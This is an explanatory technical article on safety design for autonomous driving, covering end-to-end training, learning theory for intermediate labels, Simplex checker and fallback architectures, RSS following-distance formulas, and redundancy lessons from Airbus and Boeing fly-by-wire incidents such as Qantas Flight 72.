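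Developers can remove examples of bad driving from the training data. According to Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, Elon Musk has given the example of removing rolling stops from Tesla's data. They conclude that the hand-written rules have moved from the driving software into the software that selects the data, where mistakes may be harder to find.

Their objection applies to imitation rather than joint training. A separately trained planner that copied the same drivers would learn the same rolling stop, while a jointly trained one can learn from rewards for correct driving. Benchmarks can also fail to penalize human mistakes. *SimWAM* notes that the second version of NAVSIM gives full marks on any term where the human driver scored zero, so a planner that copies the driver's violation loses nothing on that term.

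### Mobileye's three-sensor example

A different objection concerns combining sensors. In a mathematical example by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, a network trained on three sensors together does worse, for a long time, than three separately trained networks that vote.

Every quantity in the example is either +1 or −1. The correct answer, y, is equally likely to be either. The three sensor signals are

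x₁ = y r₁, x₂ = y r₂ and x₃ = y r₃ x₄ x₅.

The values r₁, r₂ and r₃ represent sensor errors. Each is −1 with a small probability ε and +1 otherwise, independently of the others. The signals x₁ and x₂ stand for radar and lidar, and each equals y unless there is an error.

The camera's data, x₃, x₄ and x₅, are harder to interpret. x₄ and x₅ are random, and multiplying all three gives y r₃, which is the right answer unless there is an error. But any one or two of them contain no information about y, so a network can't learn the pattern one piece at a time.

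If engineers train a separate network on each of three sensors, each network can reach an error rate of ε. A majority vote lowers this to about 3ε², or three failures in a million if ε is 0.001.

A network that receives all the signals soon learns to use radar and lidar. When these agree, they are almost always right. They disagree in about 2ε of all cases, and the network then has to guess, which makes it wrong half the time. Its total error rate is

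ε² + ε(1 − ε) = ε.

Radar and lidar together are therefore no better than either alone until the network learns to interpret the camera. The camera can improve the answer mainly when radar and lidar disagree, which happens in about one example in 500. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz state that the error stays at ε for a time of order T/ε, where T is the time needed to learn the camera signal alone. If learning the camera signal alone took a day, the error would stay at ε for roughly 1,000 days of joint training. They give no proof, but the small share of useful examples makes the claim plausible.

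The delay comes from gradient descent, not from any limit on what the combined network can represent. Developers could train the camera part first, or give it its own loss, and then train everything together. The example also supports training redundant channels separately, not dividing a system into perception and planning. Each of its three separate networks is end-to-end, since it learns the final answer directly from its own sensor data.

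The benefit is this large only if the sensors fail independently. If they shared a tenth of their failures, the vote would be only about ten times better than the stuck network. Real camera images also don't follow the artificial pattern in the example, and Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz report no experiment on driving data. They are Mobileye's chief executive and chief technology officer, and their presentation promotes the company's design over Tesla's, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

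### Do intermediate labels reduce the amount of data needed?

Training a network on intermediate results can give it more useful examples of rare objects. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz give the example of an agricultural vehicle, which a car sees at the roadside much more often than directly ahead. Suppose a tractor appears in one frame in 10,000 but affects the correct driving command in only one in a million. A network that must detect every vehicle gets 100 times as many useful tractor frames as one that learns only from driving commands. The first network can still be end-to-end, with one output for driving and another for the detected vehicles.

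Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also calculate how slowly rare failures disappear when developers rely on finding them on the road. Suppose a system has 1,000 separate weaknesses, each of which causes a failure once in a billion hours. Together they cause one failure per million hours. To make failures ten times rarer, developers have to fix 900 of them. With a million cars each driving an hour a day, their estimate is that this would take about three years. That assumes each day's driving reveals a new weakness, but discoveries become rarer as developers fix more of them. Allowing for this, the expected time is about 6.3 years. A modular system with the same weaknesses would have the same problem.

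Learning theory gives more general results about intermediate supervision. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) study an unknown rule that a computer applies T times, adding each result to the input for the next step. For each training example, the learner sees either every step or only the final answer. Either way, it must predict the final answer to new examples.

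The amount of data needed depends on T and on how flexible the candidate rules are. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, D, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label "yes" or "no" in every possible combination.

| Result | Examples needed with final answers only | Examples needed with every step |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | At most in proportion to D × T | At most in proportion to D × log T |
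| Hanneke and colleagues | From constant to proportional to T, depending on the rules | No growth with T |

For 1,000 steps, T is 1,000 and its natural logarithm is about 7, so the saving could be large. The saving arises because each fully labelled example shows the same rule applied 1,000 times. Joshi and colleagues prove that, for some sets of rules, a learner trained on fewer than DT/2 final answers can have at least an 80% chance of being wrong at least a quarter of the time.

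*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, April 2026), a follow-up, removed the logarithm. If the VC dimension is finite and the learner sees every step, the number of examples needed doesn't grow with T, although it may depend more heavily on D. If the learner sees only final answers, almost any growth rate between constant and linear can occur. End-to-end learning therefore has the linear rate only in the worst case.

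Showing a learner the intermediate steps can also reduce the computation it needs. Joshi and colleagues show that, for one simple family of rules, a learner that sees every step can find a suitable rule efficiently. No efficient method exists for a learner that sees only final answers, assuming a standard problem related to cryptography is as hard as researchers believe.

These results count examples, but a fully labelled example contains T labels, one for each step. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts labels instead. In its setting, learning from final answers and learning from labels on every step both require at least on the order of T labels. A learner that divides long problems into short ones and requests only selected intermediate results needs far fewer.

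Joining the short solutions lets errors accumulate again. Rajaraman and colleagues note that if a chain has L parts and each errs with probability at most 1/(4L), the whole chain errs at most a quarter of the time. With ten parts, each would need an error rate of 2.5% or less. Before joining the short solutions, their method reduces the errors in each by combining several models in a vote. It assumes that each step is deterministic and depends only on the current state and the next input.

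The large savings in data don't carry over directly to a driving pipeline, because they depend on repeating the same rule, and perception, prediction and planning are different tasks. Joshi and colleagues explain that if each step has its own rule, the data needed can grow in proportion to the number of steps, T, even when the learner sees every step. If it sees only the final answers, their upper bound on the data needed is larger by only a factor of about log T. For a pipeline of five different modules, the theory therefore gives little reason to expect intermediate labels to save many examples, though they may still make the computation easier.

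The theory also assumes that each input has one correct answer and that the training labels contain no mistakes, but on a road several manoeuvres may be acceptable and human drivers make errors. It further assumes that the test examples resemble the training examples, but a car acting on its own predictions can reach positions that no human driver did. Steering and braking labels are also easier to collect than object positions, because a human driver produces them simply by driving, while object positions need human labelling or a separate automatic process.

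These theorems compare kinds of supervision, not joint training with separate training. A jointly trained pipeline such as UniAD can learn from both intermediate labels and the final driving error.

Final answers can be easier to learn than the steps that lead to them. Hanneke and colleagues construct a set of rules with infinite VC dimension for which learning the final answer takes no training examples when the number of steps, T, is even, but is impossible with any amount of data when T is odd, even if the learner sees every step. This case is artificial, but driving has a milder equivalent. A car that detects something solid in its lane can learn to brake without learning whether the object is a sheet of plywood, a fallen sign or a man carrying either one.

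## Can a checker make a learned system safe?

Deciding when to stop can be much simpler than driving, so engineers sometimes add a simple checker and a fallback to a learned system. They then have to show that the checker catches the network's dangerous mistakes in time and that the fallback works, rather than prove that the network itself is safe.

### The Simplex architecture

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two sorting programs: a fast one that nobody has managed to verify, and bubble sort, which is slow but has been proved correct. The system runs the fast program first, allowing it to rearrange the items in a list but not change, add or delete any. A checker then confirms that the output is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the system uses bubble sort instead, so the final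 list is always correct whatever the fast program does.

The method takes little computation because checking whether a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it. With 1,000 items, the checker makes at most 999 comparisons, while bubble sort may need 499,500.

Steering and braking commands are harder to check, because often nobody can say whether a given command is correct. Sha's solution is to check whether a simple controller could still keep the system stable after carrying out the complex controller's command. If it might not be able to, the checker rejects the command. Otherwise the checker accepts it, even if the command is poor.

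Lui Sha set out this design, the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 paper. It has a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and decision logic that chooses between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant for testing new controllers safely and updating controllers while a system was running. Engineers later put it around neural networks. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the simple controller only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, so it doesn't have to do everything the network does.

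*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's set of slides on Sha's 2001 paper of the same name, describes the design. Engineers first write down the limits the system must stay within, such as a maximum engine speed. They then build the simple controller and work out its recovery region, the set of states from which this controller can keep the system within those limits and bring it back to normal. The complex controller runs the system inside this region. When the system reaches the edge of the region, the decision logic switches control to the simple controller.

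The recovery region has to be smaller than the set of permitted states. A car one metre from a wall hasn't hit anything yet, but at 50 km/h no controller can stop it in time. If linear equations describe the system well enough, engineers can calculate the largest ellipse-shaped region within the limits that the system will never leave under the simple controller. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), the simple controller takes over from a neural network if the network's next action would lead, within one time step, to a state from which the simple controller can't guarantee safety.

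Sha's group demonstrated the design with an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a motor keeps moving its base. Foo recounts that anyone could replace the control software over the internet while the pendulum was running, even with deliberately buggy code. The system detected that control was getting worse and took over before the rod fell.

With this design, engineers verify the parts around the complex controller instead of the controller itself. They have to show that the complex controller can't corrupt the simple one or the switch, that the simple controller always runs in time, and that it works despite every fault they have allowed for. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes this as one way to certify advanced controllers that can't meet current verification standards, including neural networks in aircraft.

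### Why the second controller should be simple

Sha argues for simplicity using a small model, which Foo also summarises. In this model, a program's failure rate is proportional to its complexity divided by the effort spent developing it. If a company splits a fixed budget among three equally complex versions, each fails about three times as often as one built with the whole budget.

Foo concludes that the single version is nearly always better than a three-version vote. But if the versions fail independently, voting is better under the model's own formula once the single version fails less than about 4% of the time, as any safety-critical program should. If instead a third of each version's failures are common to all three, the vote fails at least as often as the single version would.

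A component a tenth as complex, built with a third of the budget, would fail about 0.3 times as often as the complex program built with the full budget. This advantage comes entirely from the component's simplicity, so it disappears if the component has to become more complex to do its job.

### A braking example

For a car, the recovery region depends mainly on whether it can still stop in time. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives formulas for this. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into rules that a computer can check, such as not hitting another car from behind and not cutting in recklessly. The rules aim to keep the car from ever causing a crash, as long as other drivers stay within stated limits. They don't guarantee that it will never crash, since a car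 surrounded by others on a motorway can't escape if they steer into it.

The minimum safe gap between a car and the one in front is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_min or harder, and the front car brakes at b_max at most.

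Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). For illustration, let ρ be 0.5 seconds, a 2 m/s², b_min 5 m/s² and b_max 8 m/s². The safe gap is then

15 + 0.25 + 96.1 − 56.25 = 55.1 metres.

In Simplex terms, the network is the complex controller, the fixed-rule braking system is the simple controller, and a gap of 55.1 metres is the edge of the recovery region. While the gap is larger, the network can drive without restriction. Once the gap shrinks to 55.1 metres, the car has half a second to respond and must then brake at 5 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again.

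In the worst case, the front car brakes at 8 m/s² at that moment and stops after 56.25 metres. The rear car travels 15.25 metres before it responds and another 96.1 metres while braking, for a total of 111.35 metres. This equals the original gap plus the front car's stopping distance, so the rear car stops just as it reaches the front car.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend this to a whole journey by induction. Two cars can't collide without first coming too close. If the rear car always responds in this way, any period when they are too close ends with a safe gap or the rear car stopped. When several cars are nearby, the checker calculates a limit for each and applies the strictest, which keeps the calculation simple.

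The margin disappears quickly if an assumption is wrong. The table shows the result of one error at a time in the example above.

| Error | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| The checker acts at a gap of 40 metres | 44 km/h |
| The front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 38 km/h |
| The measured gap is 30% larger than the real one | 41 km/h |

Allowing for a front car that brakes at 10 m/s² would increase the safe gap to 66 metres. With no limit on how hard the front car might brake, the gap becomes 111 metres, the same as for a stationary obstacle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that such caution would prevent traffic from flowing normally, and they want regulators to set the values. The strength of the proof therefore depends on the chosen values and the measurements that go into the formula.

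### Primary, guardian and fallback

Unlike a following distance, many driving decisions aren't a single number. For these, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz propose combining three systems. The primary system gives an answer, such as the position of the lane. The guardian judges whether that answer is valid. If the guardian rejects it, the fallback system's answer is used instead. They state that if each system fails independently with probability at most e, the combination fails with probability on the order of e².

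| Primary | Guardian | Output used | Probability that the system fails in this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right, accepts | Primary | 0 |
| Right | Wrong, rejects | Fallback | (1 − e) × e × e |
| Wrong | Right, rejects | Fallback | e × (1 − e) × e |
| Wrong | Wrong, accepts | Primary | e × e |

The total is 2e²(1 − e) + e² = 3e² − 2e³, which is also the failure probability of a 2-out-of-3 vote, because the combination fails exactly when at least two of its three parts fail. If e is 0.001, the combination fails about three times in a million.

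The guardian can make two kinds of mistake, and they matter differently. Let m be the probability that it accepts the primary's answer when that answer is wrong, and r the probability that it rejects the answer when it is right. If the primary fails with probability e and the fallback fails independently with probability f, the system's failure probability is

em + e(1 − m)f + (1 − e)rf.

The next table sets e, r and f at 0.001 and changes only how often the guardian misses the primary's mistakes.

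| Share of the primary's failures that the guardian misses | System failures per million |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 3 |
| 10% | 102 |
| 50% | 501 |
| 100% | 1,001 |

A guardian that misses a tenth of the primary's mistakes makes the system 34 times worse than it would be if the two failed independently. If it misses all of them, the system is slightly worse than the primary alone, because the guardian still rejects some correct answers. Measuring the guardian's accuracy on ordinary cases won't reveal this. The primary is wrong in only one case in 1,000, so every guardian in the table could be right more than 99.7% of the time.

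The fallback can also make the same mistakes as the primary. If it is wrong in a tenth of the cases where the primary is wrong, the system will have 100 failures per million even with a perfect guardian.

### Where checkers fall short

A checker can't catch an error in information that it shares with the main system. Suppose a perception network leaves a man behind a sheet of plywood off its list of objects. A checker that applies RSS to the same list finds an empty lane and accepts the plan. It will still catch a planner that follows too closely or cuts in, but catching perception errors requires a separate path from the sensors, such as a simple test for solid objects in the lidar data.

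A checker can also do harm by rejecting good actions. Using the formula above, it makes the system safer only if

e(1 − m)(1 − f) > (1 − e)rf.

The left side is the chance that the checker prevents a failure, and the right side is the chance that it causes one. Suppose the network makes a dangerous mistake in one situation in a million, the checker catches 90% of these mistakes, and one emergency stop in 1,000 leads to a crash. The checker then does more harm than good if it rejects more than about 900 good plans in a million. If engineers make the network ten times more reliable, the limit drops to about 90. A more reliable network therefore needs a checker that rejects fewer good plans, or a safer way of stopping.

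Strictness causes other problems. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) identifies two main difficulties with Simplex, which are balancing safety against performance and avoiding sudden changes when control switches between controllers. It proposes blending the two controllers' commands with weights that change over time. This can make the handover smoother, but blending two different manoeuvres can be as dangerous as voting on each command separately.

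The fallback must be safe in the conditions where it takes over. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) extends Simplex to handle a class of physical failures as well as software failures, because a damaged system may no longer respond as its designers assumed. In the braking example, if a fault limits the car's braking to 3 m/s² and it still switches at 55.1 metres, it can hit the front car at about 71 km/h, even though the network, the checker and the switch all worked as specified. RSimplex adds a monitor that detects such changes and a fallback controller designed to tolerate them.

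Finally, some situations are hard to judge. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) identifies the switching logic as the main challenge in Simplex, since designers must clearly separate safe states from unsafe ones. They can do this for the distance to the car in front, but whether a pedestrian at the kerb will step into the road depends on posture, gaze, traffic lights and much else. A simple checker can stop the car for every pedestrian near a kerb, but the car would then be impractical in a city. A more permissive checker has to predict what people will do, probably with another neural network, which designers must also show is safe.

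### A checker simple enough to be perfect

Keeping one channel simple can also justify multiplying probabilities. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) consider two channels, either of which can bring a system to a safe state. Channel A is complex, and engineers assume it will sometimes fail. Channel B is so simple that it may contain no faults. They call it "possibly perfect", meaning it may never have a critical failure, however long it runs.

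Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. An imperfect B won't fail on every demand, so p_B is not a failure rate. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B.

The failure rates of two ordinary channels can't be multiplied this way, because difficult demands tend to make both fail. But whether B contains a fault doesn't depend on which demand arrives. Once p_A and p_B are known, a failure of A is evidence about the demand, not about whether B is perfect. The bound holds even if an imperfect B would fail on exactly the same demands as A.

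The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where one of the authors helped assess the reactor's shutdown system. The primary protection system had about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler. If assessors put the chance of a design fault in the secondary system at, say, 1%, the pair would fail on at most one demand in 100,000.

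Assessors don't know p_A and p_B exactly, and their uncertainty about one may be linked to their uncertainty about the other. For example, they might think it equally likely that the developers were careful or careless. Careful developers would give p_A = 0.0001 and p_B = 0.001, and careless ones 0.0019 and 0.019. The averages are 0.001 and 0.01, whose product is 1 in 100,000, but the average of the two products is about 1.8 in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, assessors need to estimate only three quantities to get a cautious bound that allows for this link.

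A neural network can serve as channel A, because A only needs a failure rate that someone can estimate. It would be a poor choice for B, because nobody can plausibly claim that a large trained network has no faults. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) also restricts the result to special cases in which B is simple enough to be possibly perfect.

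This limits what an RSS checker can contribute. Engineers could prove that its arithmetic is correct, but Littlewood and Rushby apply their claim of perfection to the whole channel, not just its software. If a network supplies the distance to the car in front, that network is part of the channel. Littlewood and Rushby also warn that sensor processing can be a single point of failure even when the channels that use its output differ. A better candidate for B is a switch that cuts power to a factory robot when someone opens the gate of its cage.

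Their main result also covers only failures to act. Adding a second channel that can trigger a shutdown may cause more unnecessary shutdowns, so they analyse those separately.

### Four designs for a motorway autopilot

The formulas so far treat each decision separately, but in a real car, parts can also break and stay broken. Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026), from the University of Florence and the automotive supplier TTTech Auto, simulate this mathematically in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*. They compare four designs for a car that drives itself on motorways without human supervision.

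The first design is triple modular redundancy, with three different driving channels and two identical voters. In the second, the channel-wise doer/checker/fallback design, one system drives, another can stop the car, and a single monitor checks both. The third, the layer-wise version, has separate checkers for the driving system and the fallback. In the fourth, AD-EYE, one unit sets limits on how the main channel may drive. If the main channel breaks them, a fallback takes over, but nothing checks the fallback's plans.

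In the model, a car is working, safely stopped or unsafe. Complex parts, including driving systems, monitors and fallbacks, each fail at a rate of once per 100,000 hours, which is 1,000 times the ASIL D limit for hardware failures. In the baseline case, 30% of these failures produce wrong outputs and the rest produce no output, so a broken monitor can accept bad plans or reject good ones. Voters and selectors fail a tenth as often, and only by producing no output.

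If no usable plan is left, the car carries out a stored emergency manoeuvre, which works 85% of the time. In the voting design, working channels sometimes disagree so much that there is no majority. The model uses rates of one such disagreement per 10,000, 100,000 or million hours.

Drago and colleagues calculate safety as the chance that the car hasn't reached an unsafe state, and reliability as the chance that it is still working. The table ranks the designs over periods of up to 35,000 hours.

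| Design | Safety | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise doer/checker/fallback | Highest | Third |
| Channel-wise doer/checker/fallback | Second, in the longer run | Fifth |
| Voting, rare disagreement | Third, in the longer run | Among the top two |
| AD-EYE | Fourth | Fourth |
| Voting, medium disagreement | Fifth | Among the top two |
| Voting, frequent disagreement | Lowest | Lowest |

The channel-wise design is less reliable than voting with rare disagreement because it begins stopping the car after any single failure. Voting with rare disagreement keeps the car running after one failure, but leaves it exposed if another channel then fails. If the channels disagree often, voting becomes the least safe and least reliable option, because the car repeatedly resorts to an emergency manoeuvre that fails 15% of the time.

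If every car runs until it stops or reaches an unsafe state, the order changes, and AD-EYE has the largest share of safe endings, followed by the channel-wise design. The layer-wise design drops to about the level of voting with rare disagreement, because both keep driving with broken parts. The model includes no repairs, so this long-run result matters little for a regularly serviced car. A car that covers 200,000 kilometres at an average of 40 km/h runs for only 5,000 hours in its lifetime.

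Drago and colleagues also varied the share of failures with a common cause, from about 5% to 20%. Raising this share made every design last longer on average, though only negligibly for voting with frequent disagreement. The ranking of the designs by average lifetime stayed the same, and the final split between safe and unsafe endings barely changed.

This surprising result arises because the model holds each part's total failure rate fixed, so a larger share of common-cause failures means fewer independent ones. Suppose that three complex parts each fail independently at a rate of λp and that a common cause occurs at a rate of λ(1 − p), where λ is one per 100,000 hours and p is the independent share. The combined rate of these events is λ(1 + 2p). When the common-cause share rises from 5% to 20%, the combined rate falls from 2.9 to 2.6 per 100,000 hours.

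The result doesn't show that shared mistakes are harmless in learned systems. In the model, a failure is a lasting breakdown of a part, and most breakdowns stop the part from producing output. But two networks that both miss the man behind the plywood keep running and give the same wrong answer for that one scene. The guardian calculation counts such cases directly, and raising the shared fraction from 0.1% to 10% made failures 34 times more frequent.

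Other assumptions affect the designs unequally. A less reliable emergency manoeuvre hurts AD-EYE and the channel-wise design most, because they depend on it most. When broken parts are more likely to give wrong outputs than no output, the layer-wise and voting designs end unsafely more often, especially the layer-wise design. Drago and colleagues chose the parameters from preliminary estimates and guidelines agreed with an industry working group, and didn't test the model against real cars. They gave similar parts the same failure rate in every design, so the ranking doesn't reflect how hard it would be to build a good checker.

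## What does the record of aircraft flight computers show?

Airliners have carried redundant flight computers since the 1980s, and in that time redundancy has coped well with broken hardware. The serious failures have mostly come from something the redundant channels shared, such as sensor data or an assumption in the specification.

In a conventional airliner, cables and rods link the pilot's controls to the hydraulic actuators that move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers read the controls and send electrical commands to the actuators. On the Airbus A310 of the early 1980s, digital computers controlled only the slats, flaps and spoilers, and losing those computers only added to the crew's workload. The A320, which entered service in 1988, puts all its control surfaces under electrical control, so its system was designed to be available under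 all circumstances (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001).

### Airbus: computers in pairs

*Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, treats safety and availability as separate problems. Safety means the system never sends a wrong command, and availability means it keeps sending commands.

For safety, each flight computer contains two channels. The command channel calculates where a control surface should go, and the monitoring channel checks the command channel. Each has its own processor, memory, power supply and software. If their results differ significantly, either channel can isolate the computer using relays. The monitoring channel can also put the actuator in standby by switching off a valve on it. Siewiorek and Narasimhan, in *Fault-Tolerant Architectures for Space and Avionics Applications*, add that the difference has to exceed a threshold for long enough before the channels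 disconnect the computer, so that a momentary mismatch doesn't take it out of service.

A pair like this stops working more often than a single channel would, because a fault in either half shuts down both. Airbus therefore installs several pairs. On the A340-600, four computers can control pitch, the up-and-down angle of the nose. The first primary computer normally does so. If it or one of its actuators fails, control passes to the second primary computer, then to the first secondary computer and then to the other secondary. The handover also changes which hydraulic supplies move the elevators, the tail surfaces that control pitch. Standby computers stay powered, partly to reveal hidden faults before those computers are needed.

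One of the four computers is enough to fly the aircraft, and three would meet the safety objectives. Airbus added the fourth so that the aircraft can take off on schedule with one computer broken.

The handover has to be quick. Lala and Harper put the interval between correct control inputs in such systems at 10 to 100 milliseconds, too short for a pilot to diagnose the fault and choose a replacement.

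### Where the Airbus computers differ

Identical flight computers would share the same design faults, so Airbus uses two types. On the A380, the primary computers run on PowerPC processors and the secondary computers on Sharc processors. The two types have different functional specifications, and engineers use different tools to generate their code. Within each computer, the command and monitoring channels have basically the same hardware design but different software, which makes four different sets of software in total (Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, 2004).

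The secondary computers also have fewer functions such as stall protection, and looser requirements for passenger comfort. Traverse and colleagues consider them more robust for that reason. They resemble the simple controller in a Simplex design, but that controller takes over when the aircraft nears the edge of a safe region. The secondary computers take over only when the primary computers have shut down, so they do not protect against a primary computer whose two channels agree on a bad command.

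Keeping the designs different has become harder because there are fewer electronics suppliers, so two teams that choose parts independently are increasingly likely to pick some of the same ones. Airbus now has the teams agree to choose different components. Some contact between teams therefore makes their products less alike, whereas Knight and Leveson's critics wanted programming teams kept apart.

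Traverse and colleagues report two flights on which having different types of computer proved useful, because all the computers of one type failed from a single cause while the other type remained available. On an A320, the air conditioning failed, the temperature rose, and its two identical elevator and aileron computers shut down. One batch of these computers contained a component whose temperature range didn't match the specification. On an A340, an unusual hardware failure in a single component disabled all three primary computers until a reset restored them.

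Those two cases support using different hardware. They provide little evidence about the four sets of software, because neither involved a programming mistake that another version outvoted or replaced. Comparisons between channels may have stopped such mistakes on other flights, but the engineers do not report a count.

### Boeing: nine lanes and one program

The Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, relies more on voting. *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* (Yeh, 1998) describes triple redundancy for all hardware resources: computing, electrical power, hydraulic power and communication paths.

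*Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001) describes an aircraft with three primary flight computers, each with three processing lanes, so nine lanes calculate the same commands. Within each computer, one lane transmits while the system compares the results of all three. If one lane gives a wrong result, the other two declare it failed. The three computers then exchange their commands, and each picks the middle value for every actuator.

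The system treats sensor inputs the same way. For example, it uses the middle reading of its three radio altimeters. If one altimeter has already failed and the other two disagree by more than a set amount, the computers discard both.

Exchanging commands also gives every actuator controller the same set of values. This matters because a broken component can send different data to different receivers. This is called a Byzantine fault, and it defeats a simple exchange of votes. Such faults occur in aircraft: a 2003 paper by Kevin Driscoll and others, as summarised by the safety-research group RVS, describes a series of incidents that almost led to the grounding of a major fly-by-wire airliner type. According to Siewiorek and Narasimhan, the 777 combines synchronised data with middle-value voting instead of using the heavier protocols of general computer networks.

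Bartley calls the nine lanes identical, but Siewiorek and Narasimhan report that each of the three computers uses dissimilar microprocessors. If each lane within a computer has a different microprocessor, a design fault in one type affects only one lane per computer, and the other two lanes can outvote it.

The software is much less diverse. Boeing wrote the program once, in Ada, and translated it with three different compilers. This can catch a compiler that produces wrong machine code, but a mistake in the Ada program reaches all nine lanes, which then produce the same wrong answer. Siewiorek and Narasimhan say that Boeing concentrated on getting the requirements right instead of hiring separate coding teams. They cite academic research that identified the requirements as a potential single point of failure. Separate teams given the same wrong requirement will probably all build it into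 their programs.

That reasoning leaves out ordinary coding mistakes, which separate teams would often make in different places. Boeing relied on careful development and testing to remove them. The evidence from the launch-interceptor programs doesn't show whether this was the better use of the money.

Pilots can still control the 777 if its digital flight computers fail. Four separate, mainly analogue units read the pilots' controls and drive the actuators, and in "direct" mode they ignore the flight computers. Pilots can also move two spoiler panels and the horizontal stabiliser through mechanical links. Airbus has an equivalent last resort, mechanical on the A320 and electrical on the A380, which keeps the aircraft flying while the crew restore the computers. Airbus expects never to need it and does not rely on it to meet certification requirements.

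The table shows which protection applies to each kind of fault.

| Fault | Boeing 777 | Airbus |
|---|---|---|
| One processor breaks | The other two lanes vote it out | The pair disconnects and another takes over |
| Design fault in a type of chip | Different chips within each computer | Different chips in primary and secondary computers |
| Fault in a compiler or coding tool | Three compilers | Different coding tools |
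| Mistake in the program | Careful development; direct mode | Careful development; four sets of software |
| Mistake in the requirements | Careful development; direct mode | Partly different specifications; last-resort controls |
| Fire or fragments from a burst engine | Physical separation | Physical separation |

A last-resort mode helps with a fault in the program or its requirements only if something triggers the mode. When all the computers agree on a wrong but plausible command, the automatic comparison detects no error, and a pilot may have to notice the mistake.

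The targets for the Boeing 777's data buses, which carry messages between its computers, allow very few shared failures. Siewiorek and Narasimhan give a limit of one in 100,000 per flight hour for losing one bus, one in a billion for losing two and one in 100 billion for losing all three. If single losses occur at the permitted rate, no more than one in a million of them can also involve the loss of the other two buses. Littlewood cites studies of ordinary hardware that found shared failures in 7% to 40% of cases. Boeing's engineers could justify a far lower share only by separating the buses in almost every respect, including their power supplies and position in the aircraft.

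### A fault that the aircraft already knew about

Redundant computers can process data correctly even when the data is wrong. On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 climbing on autopilot after leaving Perth for Kuala Lumpur suddenly pitched up, and its speed dropped until the stall warning sounded. The crew disconnected the autopilot, regained control and returned to Perth.

The data came from the air data inertial reference unit, which measures the aircraft's speed, attitude and acceleration. The unit contained several accelerometers so that it could keep working if some failed. One had failed years earlier, and the unit had stopped using it. When a second one failed during this flight, the software started using the first again. Johnson and Holloway quote the Australian investigators' finding that a software anomaly "allowed inputs from a known faulty accelerometer to be processed". The unit sent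 the resulting data to the flight computers, the autopilot and other systems.

The designers had assumed that a component would stay excluded once the unit identified it as faulty. The nine computing lanes did not help, because they all used the same wrong acceleration. Hecht notes in *Safety of Fly-by-Wire Systems* that practical systems usually depend on software to monitor failures and activate an alternative. That software can itself be faulty, and often it is not used in real operation until something fails.

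### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet pitched down sharply, then did so again a few minutes later. People and loose objects hit the ceiling. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau reported that at least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously.

The A330 has three reference units, each of which processes readings from one angle-of-attack sensor. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. An aircraft stalls if this angle gets too large, so the flight computers push the nose down when they detect a dangerous value. An early account of the investigation, reproduced by Cousot (2009), traces this path from the sensors through the reference units to the primary computers and the elevators. It places the first fault in an inertial reference system while the autopilot was on.

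The faulty unit produced brief false peaks in its data, including the angle of attack, while the other two units were working. A middle-value vote on every reading would have ignored the peaks, but the primary computers processed angle of attack differently. They compared all three values to detect a faulty one, then averaged the values from units 1 and 2. If either of these two differed too much from the middle value, the computers held the last good average for 1.2 seconds, long enough for a single short peak to pass. If a second peak arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ran out, the computers accepted it.

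Suppose the true angle of attack is 2 degrees and the faulty unit reports 50. The average of 50 and 2 is 26 degrees, which looks like a deep stall, while the median of all three readings (50, 2 and 2) is still 2. On this flight the computers accepted false peaks from unit 1 and commanded the nose down, although two of the three units gave correct values throughout.

The designers had allowed for a unit that fails and stays wrong, and for a single short disturbance, but not for repeated peaks with this spacing. The investigators called this a limitation in the algorithm and found no other case in 28 million flight hours in which it had forced an A330 or A340 nose-down. Comparing the computers with each other couldn't reveal the mistake because it was in the data-handling specification they all shared.

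Redundancy still limited the harm. The false commands were brief, the pilots recovered both times with much of the system still working, and they landed at Learmonth in Western Australia. Airbus then changed the algorithm. The stall protection caused the injuries by intervening while the aircraft was flying normally, which makes this an example of a checker rejecting good behaviour.

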